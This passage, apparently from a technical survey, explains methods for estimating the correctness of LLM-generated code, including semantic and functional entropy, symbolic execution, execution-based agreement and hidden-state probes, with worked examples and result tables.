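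Some methods parse each program into a syntax tree and standardise superficial details, such as variable names, before comparing. But *Code Is More Than Text* points out that these methods still treat a loop and an equivalent list comprehension as a disagreement.

### Grouping programs by meaning

Natural language has the same problem, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with it. Their method samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one cluster, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the clusters:

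H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The sum runs over the clusters, and P(C) is the share of answers in cluster C. If ten programs form clusters of six, three and one, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten programs did the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if each did something different.

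Bouchard and colleagues turn such clusters into a confidence between 0 and 1 in three ways. For the ten programs above, the results are:

| Confidence score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 1 − 0.90/2.30 | 0.61 |
| Number of clusters | (10 − 3)/9 | 0.78 |
| Equivalence rate, program in the cluster of six | 5/9 | 0.56 |
| Equivalence rate, program in the cluster of three | 2/9 | 0.22 |
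| Equivalence rate, program on its own | 0/9 | 0 |

The equivalence rate is the share of the other programs that behave the same way as a given program. It is highest for programs in the largest cluster, so it can help choose among the ten programs. Entropy and the number of clusters give all ten the same score, so their within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. They can only indicate that the problem is hard for the model.

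### Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent

Clustering requires a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. For ordinary text, researchers often use a natural-language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When Bouchard and colleagues tried a standard one on code, it put all 11 programs (the main one and ten samples) into a single cluster for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. A single cluster gives an entropy of 0 and a confidence of 1, whether the code is right or wrong.

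This probably happens because such models learn from pairs of sentences, and two programs for the same problem share most of their vocabulary. Bouchard and colleagues found that the inference model's probabilities were still somewhat informative. The average probability that two programs did not contradict each other had an AUROC of about 0.70 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, whose queries look more like English.

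The alternative, functional entropy, uses the same formula but tests equivalence differently. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input. The main program starts the first cluster. The method then compares each sample with one representative of each existing cluster and adds it to the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

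The table gives the range of AUROCs across the study's five models, with its highest-token-entropy score for comparison.

| Language | Clusters from the inference model | Functional entropy | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.62–0.71 |

Functional entropy performed far better than the inference model's clusters, but on Java it was only slightly better than token entropy. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's boilerplate makes the samples less varied. One of the three judge-based scores ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Using five samples instead of ten usually lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

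The judge sometimes groups programs that behave differently, but it more often separates programs that behave the same. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the Python programs on test inputs, about 96% of the clusters with more than one program contained only programs with identical outputs. Between 10% and 18% of the Python programs ended up outside the main cluster for their behaviour, as did up to 45% of correct SQL queries. Wrongly splitting a cluster makes correct code look doubtful, which is usually less harmful than making wrong code look safe. Using a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.07.

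Methods that ranked programs well did not always give accurate probabilities. The study's Brier scores and pass rates imply that the raw confidence from functional entropy had a skill score of about 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini's Python programs but about −0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the problems, so false splits probably made its confidence too low. On Java, none of the five models had a skill score above 0.01. Platt scaling might correct some of these errors in confidence.

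### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every input, a precise definition that ordinary text lacks. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, but it can be partially checked. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of specific values and records the conditions that lead to each path.

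One version of the circular-shift program reverses the digits when `shift >= len(digits)`, and another does so only when `shift > len(digits)`. A solver searches for an input that meets one condition but not the other and makes the outputs differ, such as shifting 12 by two. The search produces the test inputs, so nobody has to supply them.

Sharma and David sample five programs per problem and check each pair with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python. If CrossHair doesn't find an input on which the two programs behave differently within ten seconds, they go into the same cluster. If program A matches B and B matches C, all three share a cluster. Each program that doesn't run gets its own cluster. The time limit makes the model look more certain because programs that are hard to analyse count as equivalent, which is the opposite of the language-model judge's bias.

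The experiments used two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and CodeGen-6B, on LiveCodeBench. For the easy problems, the table gives the correlation between each measure and the share of tests that the model's top answer passed. Ideally, this correlation is strongly negative for the uncertainty measures and strongly positive for the answer's probability.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
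| Symbolic clusters, programs weighted by probability | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Symbolic clusters, programs weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Original semantic entropy for text | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Weighting the samples equally worked about as well as weighting them by probability, so the method can work with models that return only text. The mutual-information measure tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty by adding the model's first answer to the prompt, sampling a new answer and measuring how much the new answer depends on the first. If epistemic uncertainty is low, the first answer should have little effect on the second. Sharma and David suggest that this measure helped less because the contest problems are unambiguous, which leaves little aleatoric uncertainty to separate out.

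Their entropy formula, as printed, mistakenly adds up −log P(C) over the clusters without multiplying each term by P(C). With five equally weighted programs, a four-to-one split then scores 1.83 and a three-to-two split 1.43, so the more evenly divided samples look more certain. The usual formula gives 0.50 and 0.67, correctly ranking the three-to-two split as less certain. If the experiments used the printed version, the correct formula might do better.

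The study also tested a policy of withholding an answer when uncertainty is high. An answer counted as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. The researchers removed some of the incorrect answers to balance the data. The policy made the right decision 81% of the time with probability weights and 78% with equal weights, compared with 37% when it used the top answer's probability.

The reported rate of accepting wrong answers, 0.01% in one place and 0.02% in another, can't be right unless the true rate is zero, because even one such error among the full benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12%. The published shares also come closer to adding up to 100% if 0.01 is a proportion, meaning 1%. That would still be a low rate, but the policy achieved it by rejecting many correct answers, and these rejections made up 17% to 20% of all decisions.

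### Running the programs

Running the programs is simpler than symbolic execution, but it requires inputs. In Code-MUE, Ren and colleagues generate up to 20 for each problem. Half are boundary values chosen by data type, such as 0, −1, a very large integer, an empty list or a one-item list. A language model writes the other half as typical inputs for the task. The model doesn't supply expected outputs, because the method only compares the programs with each other.

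The method has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes N programs for the same prompt (100 in the main experiments).
2. **Run.** Each program runs on all K inputs in a sandbox, with a five-second limit. The result for each input is a return value, a type of error or a timeout.
3. **Compare.** The agreement Wᵢⱼ between programs *i* and *j* is the share of inputs on which they have the same result. Two timeouts don't count as agreement, and a program with a syntax error agrees with no other.
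4. **Summarise.** Dividing the N × N matrix W by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. The uncertainty is their entropy, known as the Von Neumann entropy, divided by its maximum:

U = −(Σ λ ln λ) / ln N

If any two programs agree on either all inputs or none, the eigenvalues are each cluster's share of the programs. The clusters of six, three and one would give eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy would be 0.90 nats as before, or 0.39 after dividing by ln 10.

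The two formulas give different results when programs agree on most but not all inputs. Suppose six of ten circular-shift programs contain `>=`, four contain `>`, and the two versions give different outputs on one of the 20 inputs. Every pair with different operators has an agreement of 0.95, and U is only about 0.05. Ordinary semantic entropy would put the two versions in separate clusters and give 0.29 on the same scale. Counting partial agreement helps tolerate harmless differences, but it also makes a fault that affects only rare inputs harder to detect. If none of the inputs had a shift equal to the number of digits, both formulas would give 0.

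Ren and colleagues tested eight models on completing functions (HumanEval), writing programs (200 MBPP problems), repairing 40 buggy programs and translating 200 programs between languages. Code-MUE had a higher AUROC than text similarity, embeddings, program length and token probabilities in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and task. On MBPP, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for clusters based on text. Its AUROC was lower for some models on HumanEval, such as 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B, and ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 on the small repair benchmark.

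Ren and colleagues labelled a problem "solved" if at least one of the 100 programs passed its tests. These AUROCs therefore measure how well uncertainty separates problems the model can solve from those it can't, not how well it predicts whether a particular program works. The rank correlation between uncertainty and passing reached −0.99 for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, but part of that correlation is automatic, because the model passed 94% of the time and programs that all pass the same tests will usually agree on other inputs too.

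In one test, the AUROC rose from 0.64 with five sampled programs to 0.77 with 25 and 0.78 with 100. With 100 programs, raising the number of inputs from four to 20 increased the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.78.

Ren and colleagues also use the agreement matrix to pick a program, choosing the one most strongly connected to the others. They report that, on problems with at least one correct sample, the accuracy of this choice often exceeded 80%, and exceeded 90% for strong models such as GPT-4.1-mini. However, picking at random would already succeed at least 94% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval.

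Correct programs can also fail to agree. One HumanEval task is to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. A model wrote programs that checked every number in turn, which is logically correct but too slow for large *n*. They all timed out, so Code-MUE gave them high uncertainty. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safe default, since a program that never finishes is of little use.

### Checking one program against the model's own tests

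*Code Is More Than Text* also runs code, but it checks a single program against ten tests that the same model wrote, including their expected outputs. The confidence is the share of tests that the program passes, so it measures agreement between the model's program and the model's tests.

The paper combines this with two other signals. One is the average of the five highest token entropies. The other compares ten solution plans that the model writes in plain language at temperature 0.8. Each plan has six to ten numbered steps and must not contain code, so differences in variable names or loops don't affect the comparison. The method matches each step with the most similar step in the other plan, using a measure of shared word sequences, and averages the similarity scores over all pairs of plans.

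The method combines the signals by ranking all programs in the evaluation set on each signal and taking a weighted average of the ranks. The tests and plans each have a weight of 0.4, and token entropy has a weight of 0.2. Across five open models and four Python benchmarks, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the strongest method borrowed from natural language.

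Most of this improvement seems to come from running the tests. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, the combination had an AUROC of 0.748. Leaving out the tests reduced it to 0.617, leaving out the plans to 0.739, and leaving out token entropy to 0.746. For Qwen3-14B, the average AUROC over the four benchmarks was 0.763 for the tests alone, 0.662 for the plans and 0.800 for the combination. Agreement between plans adds a little, but these results are mainly evidence that running code helps.

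### What disagreement proves

Unlike every other signal so far, disagreement in behaviour can prove that a model makes mistakes on a task. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be correct, at least one of the programs is wrong.

Let E be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input. A disagreement requires the first program to be wrong, the second to be wrong, or both. The chance of that is at most E + E, so

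I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I/2.

A model's error rate on a task is at least half the rate at which its samples disagree, so if 30% of comparisons show a disagreement, the error rate is at least 15%. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) proves this bound and calls the disagreement rate the model's "incoherence" on the task.

The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that each input has a single correct output. The second assumption fails when a request is vague, because correct programs can produce different outputs if they follow different reasonable interpretations. It also fails on invalid inputs. For example, a function meant for non-empty lists may either return 0 or raise an error when the list is empty, and both are acceptable. Boundary values like Code-MUE's can therefore cause correct programs to produce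 different outputs.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and 426 MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6, and the researchers compared random pairs of these programs on 1,000 inputs. They made the inputs by mutating the benchmarks' test inputs with the technique behind HumanEval+. The method never uses the expected outputs, but it starts from inputs that someone chose for the task. For a new request, a language model or an automatic input generator would have to supply those starting inputs.

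On average, disagreement appeared in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made any error. More samples and higher temperatures raised this detection rate, as these results for GPT-4o on MBPP show:

| Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2, 10 or 50 programs | 40%, 72%, 81% |
| Temperature 0.2, 0.6 or 1 | 54%, 71%, 81% |
| 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs | 68%, 71%, 74% |

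Valentin and colleagues say that the method produces no false positives. This is true for tasks, because the model's error rate on a task can't be zero when its programs disagree, but not for individual programs. If nine programs are correct and one is wrong, the method flags the task, even though a user who received one of the nine has working code.

The absence of disagreement gives a weaker assurance. According to a second theorem in the paper, a team that finds no disagreement in 299 comparisons can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of comparisons would reveal a difference. Each comparison needs two new programs, so this would take 598 programs. Reusing ten programs on many inputs, as the experiments did, requires generating far fewer programs, but the assurance then covers only those ten. Even with 598 programs, the assurance would limit only the rate of disagreement, not the rate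 of error.

### When all samples share a mistake

Low disagreement doesn't imply low error. Suppose a program has probability *e* of being wrong on a given input, and all wrong programs return the same output. Two independently sampled programs then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This probability is small when *e* is near 1 as well as when it is near 0.

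| Programs that are wrong | Pairs that disagree | Error rate the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The disagreement rate is the same whether 10% or 90% of programs are wrong, and it falls to zero when all of them are wrong. Semantic entropy has the same symmetry. The equivalence rate does worse, because when most programs are wrong, it assigns them the highest confidence.

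One HumanEval task is to return the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently wrote programs that returned even integers instead, including 10 and 12, when only single digits were correct. Ren and colleagues measured an uncertainty of 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet none of the programs passed. The researchers suggest that code for finding even integers was far more common in the model's training data.

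Samples often share the same mistake. In Valentin and colleagues' study, when the ten programs for a task never disagreed, the average error rate was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the MBPP errors may come from unclear tasks or faulty reference programs, which could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher error rate there than the older GPT-4o (30% against 28%). But a user whose request is unclear could still receive ten matching programs that do the wrong thing.

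Raising the temperature can reduce some false agreement, but it can't help if the model is very unlikely to generate the right solution. Changing how the samples are compared, whether by their text, their outputs or, as in EigenScore, their hidden states, can't help in that case either. Tests generated by the same model may also fail to help. Bouchard and colleagues warn that such tests can follow the same patterns as the model's solutions. For example, a model that interprets "even digits" as even integers could well write tests with 10 and 12 in the expected output.

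In these cases, *NeuroSym-Cal* uses the model's rating of its own program to lower the confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure agreement as the share of the ten programs that have the same standardised syntax tree. Their network uses this share and the rating, along with the lengths of the code and the reasoning, and the number of independent paths through the code.

The table gives results on LiveCodeBench for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Self-consistency is the share of the ten programs whose text exactly matches the most common one. IGLB is the group-based correction from Campos and colleagues' work on multicalibration.

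| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.115 | 0.792 |
| IGLB | 0.078 | 0.798 |
| NeuroSym-Cal | 0.072 | 0.805 |
| NeuroSym-Cal without the self-rating | 0.082 | 0.799 |
| NeuroSym-Cal with exact text matches instead of syntax trees | 0.089 | 0.798 |
| NeuroSym-Cal without agreement between samples | 0.125 | 0.745 |

NeuroSym-Cal reduced the calibration error by 37% compared with self-consistency. About three quarters of that reduction remained without the self-rating, so most of it came from the other changes, including training on labelled programs, which self-consistency lacked. Agreement between samples was still the most important input for ranking programs. The self-rating slightly improved both calibration and ranking, but these averages cover all programs, so they don't show how many of the mistakes shared between samples it caught.

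## How does a probe read correctness from activations?

Comparing samples doesn't reveal a mistake that they all contain. A probe can assess a single program because it looks for signs of error in the hidden states that a model computes as it processes the code. But someone first has to train the probe on programs known to be right or wrong.

### Fitting a probe

Klassert trained probes for four open models in five steps:

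1. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.
2. The benchmarks' tests supplied the labels. Klassert left out responses that contained no program.
3. Klassert fed each prompt and response back through the model that had written it, and stored the final layer's hidden state at one token, such as the last token of the code. For Qwen3-Coder, this is a vector of 2,048 numbers.
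4. A classifier learned to predict the labels from these vectors. Klassert used 60% of the problems for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test, and kept all programs for one problem in the same part.
5. For each test program, the classifier turned the stored vector into a probability of being correct.

The third step is approximate because Klassert generated the programs with one piece of software and replayed them with another, and the two gave slightly different token probabilities.

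The simplest classifier is a logistic regression. It uses the same logistic curve σ as Platt scaling, but with many inputs instead of one:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state and *w* contains one weight for each of its entries. The product w · h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* shifts the total up or down. Training usually chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy over N labelled programs, with yᵢ = 1 for a correct one:

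L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

More confident mistakes add more to the sum. Giving an incorrect program a 60% chance of being correct adds 0.92, and giving it 90% adds 2.30.

A probe with so many weights may overfit. Qwen3-Coder wrote 9,524 usable programs for at most 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Programs for the same problem probably have similar hidden states, so the probe has fewer than 9,524 independent examples.

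Many code probes replace the logistic regression with a small neural network, which can combine the entries in more complicated ways. Klassert found little benefit from this. On the last code token of Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs, networks with one and two hidden layers had AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.906. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, had 0.903 and trained quickly, so Klassert used it for most other experiments.

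### Directions from averages and differences

The weights of a logistic probe define a direction: the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probability. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones:

v = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

The score of a new program is then v · h. This method only fits two averages, so it is less likely to pick up quirks of individual training programs. But it can't cancel out variation in the activations that is unrelated to correctness.

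Suppose a hidden state has two entries, c + ℓ and ℓ, where c is 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones, and ℓ depends on something irrelevant, such as the program's length. If ℓ has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (1, 0) and the score is c + ℓ. When ℓ varies widely, the score mostly reflects ℓ instead of correctness. A logistic regression can learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts ℓ and leaves c.

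Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies the most. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose work Klassert describes, applied it to the differences between the hidden states of paired correct and incorrect programs, then scored new programs along the main direction. In the two-entry example, if the programs in a pair differ in length by d, their hidden states differ by (1 + d, d). If d varies widely across pairs, the main direction is close to (1, 1) and the score mostly measures length. The programs in each pair therefore need to be alike in everything except correctness.

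Neither method gives probabilities. Platt scaling can convert the scores, which again requires labelled programs.

### Probes for whole programs

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) probes five code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The probe, OpenIA, is a network with two hidden layers. In the main experiments, it reads the state of the code model's final layer at the last token of the response. The models wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval, a benchmark of 1,825 tasks from existing code repositories.

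On new problems from the benchmarks of short functions, OpenIA classified 73% to 79% of programs correctly. The table compares its accuracy in two harder tests with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which is calculated from the number of correct and incorrect programs in each benchmark.

| Model | HumanEval, after training on MBPP | Always the same answer | DevEval | Always the same answer |
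|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 66% | 53% | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 65% | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 69% | 61% | 81% | 80% |
| Code Llama 13B | 64% | 59% | 81% | 84% |
| Magicoder 7B | 56% | 73% | 77% | 76% |

On DevEval, OpenIA was about as accurate as calling every program incorrect. On HumanEval, for the two models that solved the most problems, it did worse than calling every program correct.

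But accuracy depends on the threshold, and a probe with a badly placed one can still rank programs usefully. Bui and colleagues tested this by having three of the models write several programs per problem and using OpenIA to pick one. The pass rate rose in all nine combinations of model and setting, by one to six percentage points. Because OpenIA chose among programs for the same problem, the gain can't come from recognising hard problems. Though small, it is good evidence that the hidden states contain some information about the particular program.

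Probes may perform worse on a new benchmark partly because hidden states also encode the wording of the prompts. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the F1 score was 0.79 on new problems from the same benchmarks, but 0.67 when a probe trained on MBPP was tested on HumanEval. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to the different prompt templates. The problems changed too, so this comparison can't separate the two causes, but training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72.

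In another test, they trained the probe on HumanEval programs in seven of eight programming languages and tested it on the remaining one. The average F1 score was 0.75. However, the benchmark has the same problems in every language, so the probe could have learned from the other languages which problems were hard.

Middle layers usually worked best, but a layer that suits one model may not suit another. For standalone problems, the best layer was the 16th of 32 for Code Llama 7B and the 28th of 32 for Magicoder. More training data helped only up to a point. Accuracy for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B rose from 71% with a fifth of the training data to 77% with three fifths, then levelled off.

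### Moving a probe to another benchmark

Klassert tested newer models and measured AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. The table shows each model's best result when the probe was trained on the benchmark it was tested on, and when it was trained on the other one.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, same training | LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, same training | BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
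|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A probe trained on one benchmark and tested on another always had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the test benchmark, but the test benchmark affected AUROC more than the training benchmark did. For every model, a probe trained on BigCodeBench did better on LiveCodeBench than on new BigCodeBench problems. LiveCodeBench may have a clearer mix of easy and hard problems, which would help any method that detects difficulty.

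For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.903 at the last code token, 0.880 at the first code token, and 0.863 at the first token of the response, before the model had written any code. Most of the probe's success on this benchmark could therefore come from detecting which problems are hard for the model.

Reading more hidden states did not help much. Klassert trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, on the states of all the code tokens. The network had a lower AUROC than the best single-token probe in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only high-entropy tokens, where the model was most uncertain, didn't help either. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a network that read only these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.896 for one that read only low-entropy tokens.

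Klassert's highest F1 score, 0.96 for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, is only 0.03 higher than the score from accepting every program. About 87% of the programs in that dataset were correct, so accepting them all would give an F1 score of 0.93.

### Calibration compared with corrected token probabilities

Klassert also tested a probe for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, using the data from Campos and colleagues' study of multicalibration. The probe used the last token's hidden state and had a Brier skill score (BSS) of 0.589, compared with 0.468 for IGLB, the best group-based correction of token probabilities in the comparison, and 0.377 for Platt scaling. The probe also had the highest accuracy, 85% compared with 83% for the best correction.

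Part of this lead may come from responses without any code, which the dataset includes and counts as failures. The probe could easily detect from the last hidden state that a response broke off before the model had written a program. On Klassert's own dataset, which excludes such responses, the same type of probe had a BSS of 0.481. When Campos and colleagues excluded them, IGLB had a BSS of 0.416. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the probe's advantage on actual programs is smaller than in the headline figures.

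### Containing information and using it

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information that predicts the labels, but not that the model uses this information. The probe is a separate classifier, so it can pick out a pattern that doesn't influence the next token.

Researchers have to change a pattern in the activations to find out whether it affects a model's output. Zhao and colleagues did this for stated confidence by altering the components that raised it. Bui and colleagues only read the hidden states, as did Klassert. Their results could come from a model that detects a fault and writes it anyway, or from one that does nothing resembling a judgement of the code.

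The probe may also be reading something that only correlates with correctness. It can do well by measuring length if long programs fail more often, or by detecting which benchmark a task comes from if the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Testing on new problems from the same benchmarks doesn't expose these shortcuts, because they work there too. Comparing programs for the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but shortcuts such as length could still work. Separate tests are needed to show whether a direction also predicts correctness on new kinds of code.

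A probe that detects only a correlate of correctness can still be useful for warning reviewers, as long as the correlation holds for the code it is used on.

### Scoring any set of tokens

A reviewer needs probabilities for individual lines, and lines vary in length. Gros and Devanbu therefore designed a probe that accepts any set of tokens, whether that is one operator, a line or the whole program. Let hₜ be the hidden state of token *t*, and let S be the set to score. The probe makes three calculations:

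zₜ = P hₜ

mₖ = max of zₜₖ over all tokens *t* in S

p = σ(w · m + b)

The matrix P projects each hidden state down to 32 numbers. For each of the 32 positions, the probe keeps the largest value across the set (max pooling). A logistic regression then turns the 32 maxima into a probability. Training adjusts P, *w* and *b* together and leaves the language model unchanged.

Take the faulty line of the circular-shift program, `if shift >= len(digits):`, and suppose the projection had two numbers instead of 32. With invented values and the formula p = σ(4m₁ + m₂ − 3) for the probability of an edit, the first three tokens might give these results:

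| Set | First number | Second number | Edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| `shift` | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| `>=` | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

Max pooling keeps the high value at `>=` for the whole set. Averaging would have reduced it to 0.33, and a longer line would have lowered it further. Max pooling suits the labels, which count a line as edited if even one of its tokens changes. When all the weights are positive, as here, adding tokens can never lower the edit probability. Training doesn't enforce this, so the real probe could occasionally give a line a lower edit probability than one of its tokens.

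Gros and Devanbu trained a probe on token, line and program labels together, adding the three losses with equal weight. For the main results, they used the Brier score as the loss instead of cross-entropy, and took the hidden states from the model's middle layer. They used five-fold cross-validation. Since the language model doesn't change, they could calculate its hidden states once and store them.

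### Which design choices mattered?

Gros and Devanbu tried many combinations of settings and estimated how much of the variation in the results each setting accounted for. The model that had written the code, which a tool's designer often can't choose, accounted for about 60% of the variation in BSS. The model whose hidden states the probe read accounted for 19%. No other factor accounted for more than 6%, and projecting to 64 numbers instead of 32 made no measurable difference.

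Before any rescaling, the choice of loss function accounted for 33% of the variation in expected calibration error (ECE), and a factor labelled "aggregation style" accounted for another 30%. It is unclear what the latter covers, because a separate factor called "aggregator" had almost no effect, and Gros and Devanbu also write that the pooling method made little difference.

The final layer tended to give the worst results, which fits the idea that it specialises in predicting the next token, while earlier layers keep a more general description of the code. A layer three quarters of the way up usually gave a slightly better BSS than the middle layer, but the middle layer had the lowest ECE. The preceding token's state worked about as well as the token's own.

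The table shows the BSS before and after Platt scaling. Gros and Devanbu used one fixed configuration that seemed robust, rather than the best one for each case.

| Code written by | Hidden states from | Lines | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.20 → 0.21 |
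| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | The same 7B model | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.23 → 0.25 |

The probe had positive skill even without rescaling, unlike most of the black-box estimates on the same code. These figures may be slightly too high, because Gros and Devanbu did not hold out a test set when choosing the configuration. The figures also apply only when the training data include similar tasks. When the researchers left out one benchmark during training and tested on it, the BSS for lines of GPT-4o's code never exceeded 0.08, even after rescaling.

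### Reading code written by another model

Outsiders can't see GPT-4o's activations, but they can give the code it generates to an open model and probe that model's activations instead. This method is white-box for the open model but black-box for GPT-4o, since it uses only GPT-4o's text.

A probe on an auxiliary model's hidden states can't measure GPT-4o's uncertainty about the code it wrote. Whether GPT-4o gave `>=` a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, the auxiliary model receives the same characters and computes the same hidden states. The probe instead learns to recognise code that looks faulty, or code of a kind that GPT-4o often gets wrong.

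A probe may lose little by reading the hidden states of an auxiliary model instead of those of the model that generated the code. Gros and Devanbu compared the two on code generated by the 7B Qwen model, with a 0.5B model as the auxiliary. After rescaling, using the 7B model's own states raised the BSS from 0.31 to 0.33 for lines and from 0.21 to 0.25 for tokens. But switching from the 0.5B model to the 7B one also raised the BSS by 0.03 at both levels for GPT-4o's code, which neither model had generated. The gain may therefore come from using a larger model, and these results give little reason to think that a probe benefits from the generating model's own activations in particular.

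Bui and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained the same kind of classifier on representations of the finished code from CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two older code models. On new problems from the same benchmarks, these classifiers were right 64% to 75% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for OpenIA. However, they received only the code, while the generating model's hidden states also reflect the request, which a classifier needs to tell, for example, whether `>=` or `>` is correct.

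The signs of error that a small model picks up may not be limited to code. Gros and Devanbu trained a probe only on GPT-4o's code and tested it on 1,200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of true and false answers in ordinary language. The probe had an AUROC of 0.72, but its probabilities were overconfident, and the BSS reached 0.07 only after rescaling on HaluBench itself. The probe might have learned something general about errors, or something shallower that wrong code and wrong answers have in common.

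### Finding faulty lines with fewer labels

Labeling individual lines takes a lot of work because someone has to repair each program first. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PtTrust, which needs fewer of these labels because it learns from a large amount of other code before using any line labels for generated programs. PtTrust reads one hidden state per line, at the newline token, from an early layer. Skipping the other tokens cuts the number of states to about one thirty-fifth.

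In the first stage, PtTrust trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses a hidden state *s* into a code *z* with few non-zero entries and then reconstructs it:

z = TopK(W_enc (s − b_pre) + b_enc)

ŝ = W_dec z + b_pre

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. The training loss has two parts. One is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖s − ŝ‖². The other pushes the codes of a correct line and its faulty counterpart apart until they are at least a distance ε from each other:

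max(0, ε − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖)²

Some of these pairs come from datasets of known bugs. The researchers made others by swapping or deleting lines in working programs.

In the second stage, a small network learns to rank lines by risk from their codes *z*. Training requires line labels only for a model's failed attempts at 368 Python problems. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested the network on three other tasks: editing Python code, translating between Python and Java, and repairing Java bugs from Defects4J. The table gives the share of faulty tokens that fell in the three highest-ranked lines. The plain probe is a network of the same size trained directly on the hidden states, and the token-probability score is the mean for each line.

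| Model and task | Token probability | Plain probe | PtTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B, editing | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| Code Llama 34B, translation | 15% | 33% | 42% |
| Code Llama 34B, repair | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| StarCoder2 15B, editing | 51% | 50% | 56% |
| StarCoder2 15B, translation | 15% | 12% | 40% |
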